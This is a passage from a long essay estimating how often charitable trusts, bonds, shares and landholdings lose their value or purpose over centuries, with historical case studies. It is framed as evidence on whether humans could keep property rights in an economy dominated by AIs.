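A charity that lasts for centuries may outlive the need it was created to meet. A waqf had to keep to its deed, but a common-law court can redirect a charity under the cy-près doctrine. The trustees or a public official must usually show that the charity can no longer carry out its purpose. The court then chooses a new purpose as close as possible to the donor's intention. Since 1960, English law has also let a court act when the old purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money.

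Cy-près therefore improves a charity's odds under the total-loss test, but sometimes at the expense of its purpose.

### Five attempts at very long trusts

Some donors have planned for most of their gift to come from compound interest. The best-known attempts all paid out less than their founders or contemporaries expected, or earlier than planned.

| Trust | Amount put in | Planned length | What came out | Main causes of the shortfall |
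|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, Boston | £1,000 in 1791 | 200 years | $329,300 in 1894 and nearly $5 million after 1991 | Returns below 5%, too few borrowers |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | £1,000 around 1791 | 200 years | $133,076 in 1907 and $2–2.3 million after 1990 | Defaults and poor management |
| Thellusson, England | About £600,000, plus land, in 1797 | The lives of nine descendants | Little more than the original sum, by the traditional account | Litigation, costs and low returns on land |
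| Holdeen, Pennsylvania | About $2.8 million by 1967 | 500 to 1,000 years | Income to a church from the 1970s | Courts ended the accumulation |
| Burt, Michigan | $40–90 million in 1919, by press estimates | 21 years after the last grandchild's death | $100–110 million in 2011 | Settlements with relatives, tax and weak growth |

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in a codicil to his will. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, growing it to £4,061,000. His arithmetic is sound, since money that earns 5% a year grows 131-fold in 100 years.

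But the plan needed a steady supply of reliable young borrowers. By the end of 1836, Boston had made 255 loans, according to a letter from the fund's treasurer in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*. Guarantors had repaid all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. Few people would guarantee a loan at that risk, and apprenticeship was declining. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), found that less than 6% of Boston's fund was on loan by 1836 and that the managers had made no loans since 1886.

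Boston's managers put most of the idle money with an insurance company, where it kept growing. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* gives the balance after 100 years, in 1891, as $391,000. The court's figure of $431,396 is higher because it is for January 1894. Franklin's target of £131,000 was about $582,000 at the exchange rate Boston received for his gift, so by 1891 the fund had reached two-thirds of it, earning about 4.6% a year. A difference of half a percentage point in the yearly return would explain almost the whole shortfall.

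The city then struggled to spend the money. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and lost, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, and a dispute over who legally managed the fund lasted until 1904. The technical school financed by the first payout did not open until 1908. In 1958 the state legislature tried to give the school the rest of the fund, but the court refused to end the trust early. The school's managers argued that Franklin's only purpose had been to make loans, which was now impossible. The judges thought he had also wanted to make large gifts to the city and state after 100 and 200 years, and that this was still possible. They noted that the school had relied on a special statute instead of cy-près, under which it would have had to compete with other charities for the money.

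*Reliving the 200-year Saga of Benjamin Franklin's Massachusetts Trust* (Rounds, 2012) describes the last dispute over the trust, which was fought both in court and in politics. In 1993 the court ruled that the trust had expired on 30 June 1991 and that the city and state, not the school, were entitled to nearly $5 million (Nealon, 1993, *Boston Globe*). That was about 28% of the $18 million Franklin had projected, at the same exchange rate. The school still got much of what it wanted, as Boston devoted its share to the school, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*.

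Philadelphia's fund had only $172,350 by 1907. The Monitor lists incompetence, defaults, incomplete records and graft among the two cities' problems. Michael Meyer, who wrote a history of the funds, told The Spokesman-Review that Boston put investment ahead of lending, whereas Philadelphia managed its money less well but kept closer to Franklin's wishes. The balances suggest that Philadelphia's management hurt the fund mostly before 1907. The fund grew by about 3.2% a year until then, but what remained after the first payout grew by nearly 5% a year until 1990.

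Franklin's funds fell short of his projection but far outgrew inflation. Prices rose very roughly fifteenfold over the two centuries, so £1,000 ($4,444) in 1791 was equivalent to about $67,000 in 1991. Boston's final balance alone was about 75 times that. The Boston fund easily passed the tests of total and partial loss, but its loans to young tradesmen ended after 95 years.

#### Thellusson, Holdeen and Burt

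Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died. Contemporaries feared it would reach £19 million or more. The courts upheld the will because it stayed within the rule against perpetuities, but in 1800 Parliament sharply limited how long anyone else could accumulate income. The last of these nine descendants died in 1856, and the House of Lords had to decide which heirs should inherit. At 3% a year, an original sum of £600,000 would have grown to about £3.4 million in 59 years. If the traditional account is right that the heirs received little more than the original sum, legal and management costs took nearly all the growth.

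Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were to accumulate most of their income for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania, so that it could abolish taxes. At 4% a year, $2.8 million would become about $920 trillion after 500 years. The plan lasted only a few decades before Pennsylvania's courts, in the 1970s, found the accumulation unreasonable and ordered the trusts to pay their income to the Unitarian church. Holdeen had meant the church to receive only a small part of it.

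The Michigan lumber magnate Wellington Burt gave most of his children small annual incomes and made his later descendants wait for the fortune. He died in 1919, his last surviving grandchild died in 1989, and 12 descendants divided the money in 2011. Gwern estimates that the fortune lost about 75% of its value after inflation, and the press estimates are broadly consistent with that. Prices rose about thirteenfold, so $40 million in 1919 was worth some $520 million in 2011, and the heirs received about a fifth of that. If the estate was instead worth $90 million, they received less than a tenth of its inflation-adjusted value.

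Some of that money may never have entered the trust. Burt's relatives contested the will and obtained early settlements, and the federal estate tax at the time took up to 25% of the largest fortunes. If settlements and tax removed a quarter of a $40 million estate, the remaining $30 million lost 72–74% of its real value, very close to Gwern's figure. It isn't clear how much of this loss came from fees and annual payments and how much from poor investment.

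We can't estimate a hazard rate from these five cases, because people remember them for their famous founders or strange plans, and nobody has a list of all the similar trusts that other donors attempted. The cases show that the projections relied on an unbroken return, with no lawsuits, taxes or changes in the law. Holdeen's case also suggests that the most ambitious plans face an extra danger, because courts and legislatures have a reason to stop a fund long before it could own a large part of the economy.

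### Counts of colleges, hospitals and foundations

The Oxford and Cambridge colleges come closest to a founding list, because historians know roughly when each college was founded and what happened to those that disappeared. Founders created about 23 colleges for secular clergy and scholars before 1500, and 20 still exist. Cambridge's King's Hall and Michaelhouse became part of Trinity College, and God's House became Christ's College. Religious orders founded about six more. Five closed in the Dissolution of the monasteries, and the sixth became Magdalene College.

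By 2026, the 29 colleges had existed for a total of about 15,000 years. Five closed, which gives a hazard rate of 0.03% a year. Counting the four colleges that continued only under a successor doubles the rate to 0.06%. Both rates are much lower than those for Bursa's cash waqfs, but all five closures came from one event, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The other colleges also came close to being dissolved. A law of 1545 allowed Henry VIII to dissolve colleges as well as chantries, and he had Cambridge's property surveyed before deciding to spare it.

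The colleges did worse at keeping their purpose. Most founders wanted fellows to pray for their souls, and the Reformation ended those prayers. But founders also wanted the colleges to educate, so whether a college failed the purpose-loss test depends on which aim mattered more to its founder.

Medieval hospitals, most of which housed the poor and sick instead of treating disease, were less secure. Historians have identified more than 1,000 hospitals and almshouses in medieval England. By one count, nearly half of those open in the 1520s had closed by 1560, a loss rate of almost 2% a year. A few, such as St Bartholomew's in London and the Hospital of St Cross in Winchester, have lasted for almost 900 years. No reliable count exists of how many survive today. If 1,000 hospitals opened around 1250 on average and 50 to 100 still exist, which is only a guess, the long-run loss rate is 0.3% to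 0.4% a year. The lists of founded hospitals also leave out houses that vanished without a record.

A parliamentary commission that began work in 1818 made a much bigger list, recording nearly 29,000 charitable trusts in England and Wales over almost two decades, according to Gift Planning History. Its reports could be used to measure how many of those trusts survive today, but nobody seems to have traced them all. The reports can't show how many earlier trusts had failed, because the commission was recording those that still existed.

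There is no survival count for old American foundations either. *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions* (Adam, 2026) notes that between 1890 and 1930 donors created about 50 foundations with at least $1 million in assets. Those 50 would make a good starting list for a count. The Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913, still has $6.4 billion. But some donors wanted their foundations to close eventually. *Forever is a Long Time* (Thelin and Trollinger, 2010) quotes John D. Rockefeller, who had doubts about a permanent endowment for an educational project because "Forever is a long, long time." His General Education Board closed in 1964 and should count as a censored case, not a failure.

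At least one proposal has also threatened all American foundations at once. *Perpetuity or Bust*, by Mintz and Hagle, recounts that Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting foundations' lives to 25 years in 1969. The Senate rejected the idea, and Congress instead made foundations pay out a minimum share of their assets each year, now 5%.

### When the purpose stays the same and the world changes

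In 1919 the Chicago windmill manufacturer La Verne Noyes left $3.5 million for scholarships for American veterans of the First World War and their descendants. He told the trustees to award them regardless of race, sex, religion or politics. The national fund dissolved in 1937 and divided its assets among 46 colleges and universities, which still follow his rules. A historian who looked only for the original fund would record a loss after 18 years, although the scholarships have lasted more than a century.

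Adam argues that the purpose has become much less inclusive. More than a quarter of Americans have no ancestors who lived in the country before 1945, and he says the scholarships now mainly help white Christians. Cy-près can't fix this, because the funds are solvent and have plenty of eligible applicants.

But the rule has also become easier for some families to meet. If one in five men of the right generation served, a student whose father belonged to it would have had a 20% chance of qualifying through him, while a student with four great-grandfathers from it would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4). Eligibility has widened among families who were in the country in 1918, but most families who came later remain excluded. Noyes's wording is unchanged, but whether it still serves his purpose depends on whether he mainly wanted to reward soldiers' families or to open colleges to people whom others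 excluded.

The school that the chocolate manufacturer Milton Hershey founded in 1909 has changed its rules far more. It began as a home for poor, white, orphaned boys. It admitted Black boys in 1968, children of single or divorced parents from 1976, and girls from 1977. Its endowment has grown from $60 million of company shares in 1918, about $1.3 billion in today's money, to more than $23 billion. It spends about $90,000 a year on each of its 2,100 students and still has a surplus of over $850 million.

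Adam thinks courts have applied cy-près haphazardly in this case. In 1963 the foundation got permission to spend $50 million on a medical school, but in 1999 it could not get permission to spend $25 million on training teachers of at-risk children, which looks closer to Hershey's aim. The endowment is a financial success, but the law gives the trustees few ways to use most of it.

### What happens when the last donor dies

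Stories of drift are hard to generalise from. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, the legal scholar Brian Galle looked for a measurable change in foundations' behaviour once all their donors had died. He combined tax returns with a directory of large American foundations that recorded which donors were living. His main analysis covers about 6,200 foundations between 1960 and 1998. It compares each foundation's behaviour when it had one living donor with its behaviour when it had none, allowing for the foundation's age and size, the year, and trends in its state.

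When the last donor died, overhead (the share of spending that goes to administration instead of grants) rose by about 12%, or two percentage points from an average of 16.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase is about 4% to 21%. The payout rate, the share of assets spent each year, fell by about 7%, or 0.6 percentage points from an average of 9.1%.

Galle thinks managers were putting their own comfort and job security ahead of the donors' wishes. The exact date of a death is fairly random, so a sudden change just afterwards is hard to attribute to the institution's gradual ageing. He also ran a placebo test. If foundations just had to pay for work that donors used to do for free, losing one of two donors should raise costs as well. He found no statistically significant change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise or fall.

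Galle could not exclude another explanation, that some donors wanted the foundation to pay salaries and expenses to their heirs. The fall in payout is also open to doubt. Many donors leave their foundation a large final gift, which raises its assets at once, while grants may take years to catch up. Such a gift would lower the payout rate even if the managers followed the donor's wishes. This explanation fits less well with Galle's finding that payout kept drifting down towards the legal minimum of 5% for years afterwards. When he used a smaller dataset with more financial controls, the overhead effect was nearly twice as large, but the payout effect was no longer statistically significant.

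The study is good evidence that supervision matters, but only indirect evidence of purpose drift, because a foundation can spend more on its offices and still support the same causes. Galle suspects that managers who depart from donors' wishes on costs depart further in their choice of causes, which is harder to check, but he did not measure this.

Defenders of perpetual foundations reply that slow spending is often what the donor asked for. Mintz and Hagle, lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, take no side on how much foundations should spend but set out the case for permanence. A donor who chooses a perpetual foundation wants to help future generations, whose problems may be worse than ours. A foundation that spends heavily in a crisis may have to sell investments when prices are low. They cite a simulation for 1950 to 1998 in which a foundation that paid out 5% a year was making larger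 annual grants by 1968 than one that paid out 6%. The 5% foundation would have taken longer to match the other's total giving, because it had to make up for 18 years of smaller grants.

This argument depends heavily on investment returns. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, found that foundations earned about twice as much as earlier industry-funded studies had claimed. If so, many foundations could spend well over 5% and still last indefinitely. Higher returns would not justify the extra overhead, though some of it may pay for expertise that donors undervalue.

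The two sides also disagree about what donors want. According to Adam, some lawmakers once wanted to make foundations close within 40 years. In a survey, 85 rich donors were far less keen to set up a foundation under that limit. Galle found that donors spend fastest shortly before they die. Both findings can be true of the same people, who may want a permanent institution but trust their own judgement more than their successors'.

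Permanence also requires giving those successors some freedom. Mintz and Hagle cite a 2020 study of the governing documents of the 50 largest American foundations, which found that trustees had more room to adapt than they may realise and that many had amended the founders' intentions. The retail magnate Julius Rosenwald instead limited how long his successors would run his foundation, which built schools for Black children in the segregated South. He required it to close within 25 years of his death, and it spent its money and closed after 16.

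## Government bonds and company shares

Most endowments and family trusts now keep their capital in bonds and shares, so they depend on promises made by governments and companies. The simplest of these claims is the perpetual bond. The issuer keeps the buyer's money and promises a fixed payment every year, with no date for repayment. A holder who wants cash has to sell the bond to another investor, at a price that depends on interest rates:

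price = yearly payment / market interest rate

A bond that pays £3 a year sells for £100 when investors expect a return of 3%, and for £50 when they expect 6%.

### Two bonds without an end date

In 1648 Lekdijk Bovendams, a Dutch water board that looked after dikes on the lower Rhine, sold a bond for 1,000 guilders to help pay for work on the river. Yale University now owns it. In 2015 a Yale curator, Timothy Young, travelled to the Netherlands and collected 12 years of interest, which *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age* puts at €136.20, or €11.35 a year.

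The principal of 1,000 guilders converts to €454, so the bond pays 2.5%. It originally paid 5%, but the water board later cut the rate. Dutch consumer prices rose very roughly 25-fold between 1648 and 2015, so by the time of Young's visit the principal had lost about 96% of its purchasing power. The yearly payment had lost about 98%, because the rate had also halved.

The bond still pays because the water board continues through a successor. The board dates from 1323, and its successor operates in the province of Utrecht, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. People who live behind a dike need a water board under any government. Creditors of the Dutch state did worse, because Napoleon cut the interest on the national debt to a third of its previous level in 1810.

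We can't calculate a survival rate from one surviving bond, though. The water authority knows of only five from the series, and nobody seems to have counted how many its predecessor sold. 24oranges' *Dutch centuries-old bond keeps paying interest* reports that someone has to collect the interest at least once a generation, so some of the other bonds may have lapsed because families forgot about them.

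Britain first issued its best-known perpetual bonds, the consols, in 1751, according to Amusing Planet's *The 17th Century Bond That’s Still Paying Interest* (2018). They paid 3% at first and 2.5% from 1903. When the government repaid the last of them at face value in 2015, British prices were about 200 times as high as in 1751, so £100 bought what 50p had bought then. Prices only about doubled between 1751 and 1914, and most of the increase came in the next 101 years, when they rose roughly a hundredfold after Britain left the gold standard.

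The government could also legally reduce the interest on some of its bonds. It sold 5% War Loan in 1917 to pay for the First World War and converted the debt into a 3½% bond in 1932, according to the Debt Management Office. Because it had the right to repay the old bond early, it could offer holders a choice between their money back and 30% less income. Most took the lower income, and the government repaid the remaining £1.9 billion of the new bond in 2015.

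Holders of such bonds get most of the value in the early decades. The government paid £1.26 billion in interest on the 4% Consolidated Loan of 1927 before repaying the last £218 million, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government to Repay £218m of First World War Debt*. The loan must once have been larger, since 4% of £218 million for 88 years is only about £770 million. Prices rose roughly 60-fold over those years, so the final repayment returned less than 2% of the purchasing power originally lent.

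### What inflation does to a fixed payment

If prices rise at a rate i each year, a fixed sum keeps this fraction of its purchasing power after t years:

V = 1 / (1 + i)^t

After a century, 2% inflation leaves 14% of the purchasing power, 3% leaves about 5%, and 5% leaves less than 1%.

Actual currencies have often lost value faster than in the 3% example. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) covers 35 markets, some of them since 1900. American inflation has averaged 2.9% a year since 1900, so goods that cost $1 then cost $38 now. Only two of the 35 markets had lower inflation.

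| Fixed sum | Period | Rise in prices | Purchasing power left | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal of the Dutch bond | 1648–2015 | About 25-fold | 4% | 0.9% |
| British consols | 1751–2015 | About 200-fold | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 4% Consolidated Loan | 1927–2015 | About 60-fold | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| One US dollar | 1900–2025 | 38-fold | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The last column applies the survival formula to purchasing power instead of the number of surviving claims. The older price indices are rough, but a 25% error in the Dutch index would change the yearly loss by less than 0.1 percentage points.

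Bondholders can offset inflation by reinvesting part of their interest. Long-term US government bonds returned 4.6% a year before inflation and 1.6% after it. A holder who spent only the 1.6% and reinvested the rest preserved the capital's purchasing power, while one who spent all the interest was left with a thirty-eighth of it. Investors can also buy bonds whose payments rise with prices, which Britain has sold since 1981 and the United States since 1997. These largely remove the inflation risk if the government keeps measuring prices honestly.

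### Why investors kept lending to defaulters

A government can also stop paying. *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) covers 266,000 monthly prices of government bonds traded in London and New York between 1815 and 2016. The bonds came from up to 91 countries and promised payment in a foreign currency, so the borrowers couldn't shrink the debt by printing their own money.

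Many of these borrowers defaulted repeatedly. *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, counts seven defaults by Greece since 1826, nine by Venezuela and ten by Mexico. Yet a portfolio spread across all the bonds earned more than 6% a year after inflation, about as much as shares and 3 to 4 percentage points more than the safest government bonds.

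Part of the explanation is that most defaults were partial. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, studied 205 periods of default on foreign private lenders since 1815. The average "haircut", the share of a debt's present value that lenders lost when the government replaced it with a new one, was about 45%. In roughly half of the settlements, the government still owed the full face value but had longer to pay. Governments fully repudiated their debts in only about 3% of defaults, or some six cases, during wars, revolutions or the break-up of countries.

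Converting these counts to a yearly rate requires an estimate of how many countries had foreign debt. If the average was 50, the 205 defaults occurred over about 10,450 country-years, or 2.0% a year. The rate would be 2.5% with 40 borrowers and 1.4% with 70. Full repudiation, the only one of these outcomes that counts as a total loss, occurred at a rate of about 0.06% a year.

High interest made up for the losses. Suppose an investor puts £100 into the bonds of each of 100 countries, and the bonds pay 7% a year. If two countries default each year and their bonds lose 45% of their value, the investor receives about £700 in interest and loses £90 of capital. That is a net return of 6.1%, compared with 4% on safe bonds. Defaults would cancel the extra interest only if each country defaulted about once every 15 years. Even Mexico averaged about one default every 19 years.

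But an investor had to be diversified to earn this return, and many weren't. The prices also come from London and New York, two cities that no revolutionary government or foreign army captured in those two centuries. A Russian who held the same portfolio through a bank in Petrograd would probably have lost it in 1917, even if the foreign borrowers had kept paying.

Defaulters could usually borrow again, though sometimes after a long wait. Greece defaulted on its first foreign loans in 1826, settled with its creditors only in the late 1870s, soon borrowed again and defaulted in 1893. More recent defaulters have waited less time. Christine Richmond and Daniel Dias (2009) estimated that countries regained some access to foreign lenders about six years after a default on average, and full access after about eight. Larger losses for creditors may delay that return, which gives a government a reason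 to limit those losses, but only while it still wants to borrow from them.

### When bondholders lost almost everything

Governments that repudiated all or most of a debt had usually just come through a revolution or a war.

| Debt | What holders lost | Later settlement |
|---|---|---|
| French government debt, 1797 | Two-thirds of the principal | None for the lost two-thirds |
| Russian state debt, 1918 | Everything, including most of an estimated 12 billion gold francs held in France | $400 million to French claimants from 1997 |
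| German war debt, by 1923 | 154 billion marks became worth about 15 pfennigs | 2.5% of face value, and up to 12.5% for original holders |
| Chinese foreign bonds, by 1949 | All remaining payments, including on the £25 million loan of 1913 | £23.5 million for British claims of all kinds in 1987 |

France's revolutionary government seized the church's land in 1789 to help pay the state's creditors, but it still defaulted on them in 1797. A law passed that September kept one-third of each holding as interest-paying debt and repaid the rest in vouchers that holders could use to buy confiscated land. The vouchers soon lost nearly all their value. Historians estimate that the law cut the annual interest bill from about 240 million francs to 80 million. The government paid even this reduced interest in paper until 1800.

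The Bolsheviks cancelled Russia's debts in February 1918, three months after they abolished private ownership of land. Russia settled with France for $400 million almost 80 years later. A gold franc contained 0.29 grams of gold, so the debt of 12 billion gold francs would have been worth about $37 billion at the 1997 gold price. The settlement was about 1% of that, before counting any unpaid interest, and it also had to cover other French property claims.

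Inflation made Germany's First World War debt almost worthless, though the government never formally cancelled it. By November 1923 prices had risen so much that the government could replace a trillion old marks with one new one, and the whole debt was worth less than a loaf of bread. Many German charities had kept their endowments in government bonds because the law treated them as especially safe. A 1925 law restored a small part of the bonds' value. Original holders did better than people who had bought the bonds cheaply later, but most had to wait for a yearly draw to pick their bonds for repayment.

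China's imperial government sold £6 million of railway bonds abroad in 1911, and the republic sold another £25 million of bonds abroad in 1913. The republic stopped paying during its war with Japan, and the communist government that took power in 1949 refused to recognise the debts. The 1913 loan was due for final repayment in 1960, so its holders missed about 20 years of interest at 5%, as well as the outstanding principal.

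The French and German losses fell mainly on each government's own citizens. Graf von Luckner and colleagues studied only debts to foreign lenders, so the average haircut of 45% they found is weak evidence of what a government can do to domestic savers, who usually hold its own currency.

### Shares and the markets that closed

If AI companies come to produce most of the world's income, many people would own their part through shares. A share does not promise a fixed sum, and a company can usually charge more when prices rise, so inflation does not automatically destroy its value. But the owner still needs a state that recognises the company and its register of shareholders.

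American shares, which have the best-known record, returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025, according to Dimson and colleagues. With all dividends reinvested, that multiplied an investor's purchasing power about 3,300-fold. Shares beat bonds and short-term government bills in all 21 countries with an unbroken record. However, this comparison suffers from survivorship bias, because it includes only countries fortunate enough to have an unbroken record.

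To measure how much luck mattered, Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann (1999) gathered share prices from 39 markets in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, including some that had closed because of war or nationalisation. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the fastest of any country. The median for the others was 0.8%. These figures exclude dividends, which would have added several percentage points, but they do so for every country, so the gap is still large.

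Jorion and Goetzmann's sample of 39 markets includes Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania, which all nationalised their main companies after the Second World War. It omits Russia and China, where shareholders lost everything after the revolutions of 1917 and 1949. Investment Officer notes that the data behind the yearbook now include such permanent losses.

A market can also survive while its investors lose nearly everything. Japanese and German shares each lost roughly nine-tenths of their real value in the 1940s. Those shares failed the partial-loss test by a wide margin, although investors who kept them for another few decades recovered the loss.

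Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty (2022) corrected for survivorship differently. In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, they studied 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. They classified each country by how developed it was at the time, not by how rich it is today, so the sample includes Argentina and Czechoslovakia, whose markets later did badly. They then joined random stretches of these records into many possible 30-year histories. An investor in a single country's market lost purchasing power in 12% of them, compared with about 1% when only American data were used.

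That 12% reflects poor returns as well as confiscation, so it is not a hazard rate for total loss. But it shows how misleading the American record can be for someone who can't know in advance which country will do as well as America has.

Shareholders also face dilution as new industries grow. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and now make up less than 1%. Even so, Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares outperformed both the market and the newer industries that competed with them. A shareholder could use the dividends to buy into those industries. Beren's landowners fell behind industrialists, but railway shares show that owners of an old asset don't always fall behind when a new technology takes over.

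### The yearly risk of losing a whole market

The closures allow a rough estimate of the hazard rate for a national stock market. Jorion and Goetzmann's 39 markets, together with Russia and China, make 41. Six of them ended in the total loss of shareholders' claims. The others include the 21 with unbroken records since 1900, which contribute 2,646 market-years (21 × 126). If the remaining 14 contribute about 80 years each, they add 1,120. The four in eastern Europe lasted about 27 years each between the wars, adding 108, and Russia and China add 68 from 1900 onwards. The hazard rate is then

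h = 6 / 3,942 = 0.0015

or 0.15% a year, which gives a half-life of about 460 years. The six losses came in at most three separate waves: the Russian Revolution, the Soviet takeover of eastern Europe and the Chinese Revolution. With only three independent events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.45% a year. Even three may be too many, since the Soviet Union helped to bring about the later two.

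The estimate also depends on which markets are included and which are counted as total losses. Egypt nationalised most of its large companies in the early 1960s and offered bonds in return. Counting Egypt as a total loss would raise the rate to 0.18%. Cuba's market, which disappeared after the revolution of 1959, is not in the sample. Adding markets like Cuba's would raise the rate further, while adding small markets that survived would lower it.

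At a loss rate of 0.15% a year, a national stock market has an 86% chance of surviving a century. That rate is close to the 0.14% a year for mass seizures of church land. A fixed payment loses value much faster, probably by 2% to 3% a year in a fairly stable modern currency. At 2.9%, every holder is left with about 5% of the payment's original purchasing power after a century, even if the issuer never misses a payment. Foreign bondholders face default as well as inflation.

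An investor can reduce the risk to shares by holding them in many countries. At a hazard rate of 0.15% a year, someone with equal amounts in 40 markets would expect to lose about 14% of them over a century, whereas someone in a single market would have a 14% chance of losing everything. Russia made up roughly 6% of the world's stock market in 1900 and China less than 1%, so an average year's return could replace about what a worldwide investor lost in the two revolutions. Jorion and Goetzmann also found that a worldwide index weighted by the size of each economy rose by about 4% a year, close to the American figure and far above the median country's.

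Spreading money across countries protects investors less today than it did in 1900, when the world's stock market was more evenly divided. American companies now make up about 62% of its value, according to Dimson and colleagues, so an investor who buys shares worldwide in proportion to market value has most of the money under one legal system. Governments can also seize foreign-owned assets in wartime. The United States seized German-owned companies and patents during both world wars, and the owners would have kept their property longer if they had invested at home.

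## Owners who had become weak or were no longer needed

Most of the owners in earlier sections had some way to protect themselves. Abbots sat in Parliament, landlords had soldiers or votes, and foreign lenders could refuse the next loan. An owner who can't defend a claim, and whose work nobody needs, may be much more likely to lose it. Some writers expect humans to be in that position among AIs. The nearest historical cases are peoples who met a technologically stronger society, rich minorities with little political power, British landowners in an industrial economy, and pensioners.

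### Land loss in the United States

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) is the fullest measurement of the land Native nations lost. The researchers located each nation at the earliest date they could document, using treaties, land cessions, later court claims and the nations' own archives. Many nations moved with the seasons and had no fixed borders, so the researchers recorded which counties each had used. They then matched each nation to its present reservation or other recognised area on census maps.

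Native nations once had a documented presence on 7.0 million square kilometres of the 48 contiguous states. Their recognised areas now cover 427,000, a reduction of 93.9%. The reduction is 98.9% if land used by several nations is counted once for each. About 42% of the nations have no recognised land at all. Among the rest, the median nation has 0.4% of its former area. Their present land gets about 23% less rain than their former land and is less likely to lie over oil or gas, although it is also lower and flatter, which may suit farming.

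The county method probably exaggerates the losses of individual nations, because it counts a whole county as the land of a nation that used only one valley in it. Gaps in the early records make the losses look smaller. The present-day figure also includes large parts of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. Elsewhere, too, a tribe's recognised area can differ from the land it owns. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Ute Tribe has jurisdiction over about 1.5 million acres of its Utah reservation but no right to the proceeds if the government sold that land, according to KSL's *Court rejects Ute Tribe bid for ownership of 1.5 million acres*.

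From 1776 to 2021, the fall in total area gives a hazard rate of −ln(0.061)/245, or 1.1% a year. Under the total-loss test, with each nation as one owner, the rate is 0.22%, because 58% of the nations still have some land. The lower rate is misleading, since nearly all of those nations lost far more than half of their land.

### The Black Hills, from treaty to award

In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation that included the Black Hills, in present-day South Dakota. No later transfer would be valid unless three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed it.

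The U.S. Supreme Court later described how the promise failed. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer confirmed that the hills contained gold. The government offered $6 million for them the following year, but Sioux leaders wanted at least $70 million. The army kept prospectors out until November 1875, when President Grant secretly decided that it should stop resisting them, and war followed. The Sioux who surrendered lost their weapons and horses and came to depend on government food. In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for more food unless they gave up the hills. Only about 10% of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

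The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920. They filed a claim in 1923 and lost in 1942, because the judges thought they had no authority to question the price. They lost again in 1954 before a new commission for Indian claims. They persuaded it to reopen the case because their former lawyer had prepared it badly, and won in 1974. A year later the Court of Claims said that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history, but ruled that the 1942 defeat prevented the Sioux from collecting interest. Congress waived that defence in 1978, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, plus 5% annual interest.

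The payout for the Sioux Nation's stolen land totaled about $106 million (Giago 2022, *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land*). That matches 5% simple interest on $17.1 million over 103 years, which gives about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have produced about $2.6 billion, so the payout was about 96% less than an investor who reinvested at 5% would have had.

The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would have meant selling the Black Hills. The government holds it in trust and has not published the balance. *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request* (Nauman, 2025) reports speculation that the interest is worth over $1 billion, while Jace Weaver's introduction to Blackmun's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the fund above $2 billion. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation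 that would return federal land in the hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* (Rooney, 2026) dates the initiative to 2020.

The Sioux lost all claim to the land itself in 1877. American courts eventually gave them a remedy, but only after Congress had twice allowed them to sue and had removed a legal obstacle to their case.

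### Tasmania and the Cherokee

The British signed no treaty with the Aboriginal people of Tasmania and paid them nothing. Several thousand lived there when settlers arrived in 1803. Fighting intensified in the 1820s as sheep farms spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. Colonists killed several hundred Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive out the survivors. The government later moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, and only 47 of that community were alive in 1847.

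In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi tells host Daniel Filan that Tasmania was an extreme case, because about 10,000 years of isolation had left an enormous technological gap and the Tasmanians and the colonists had never shared a system of property. He thinks conquerors usually leave much of the existing property in place because that makes a country easier to run. For example, Spain made the Aztec royal family into nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India.

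Filan gives the case more weight. A gap that is small at first may grow as large as the one in Tasmania, and conquerors who don't take everything often still take a lot. He also worries that a system of property rights is hard to repair once broken. Guive agrees that one seizure could lead to others, but thinks the stronger parties might police each other to prevent it.

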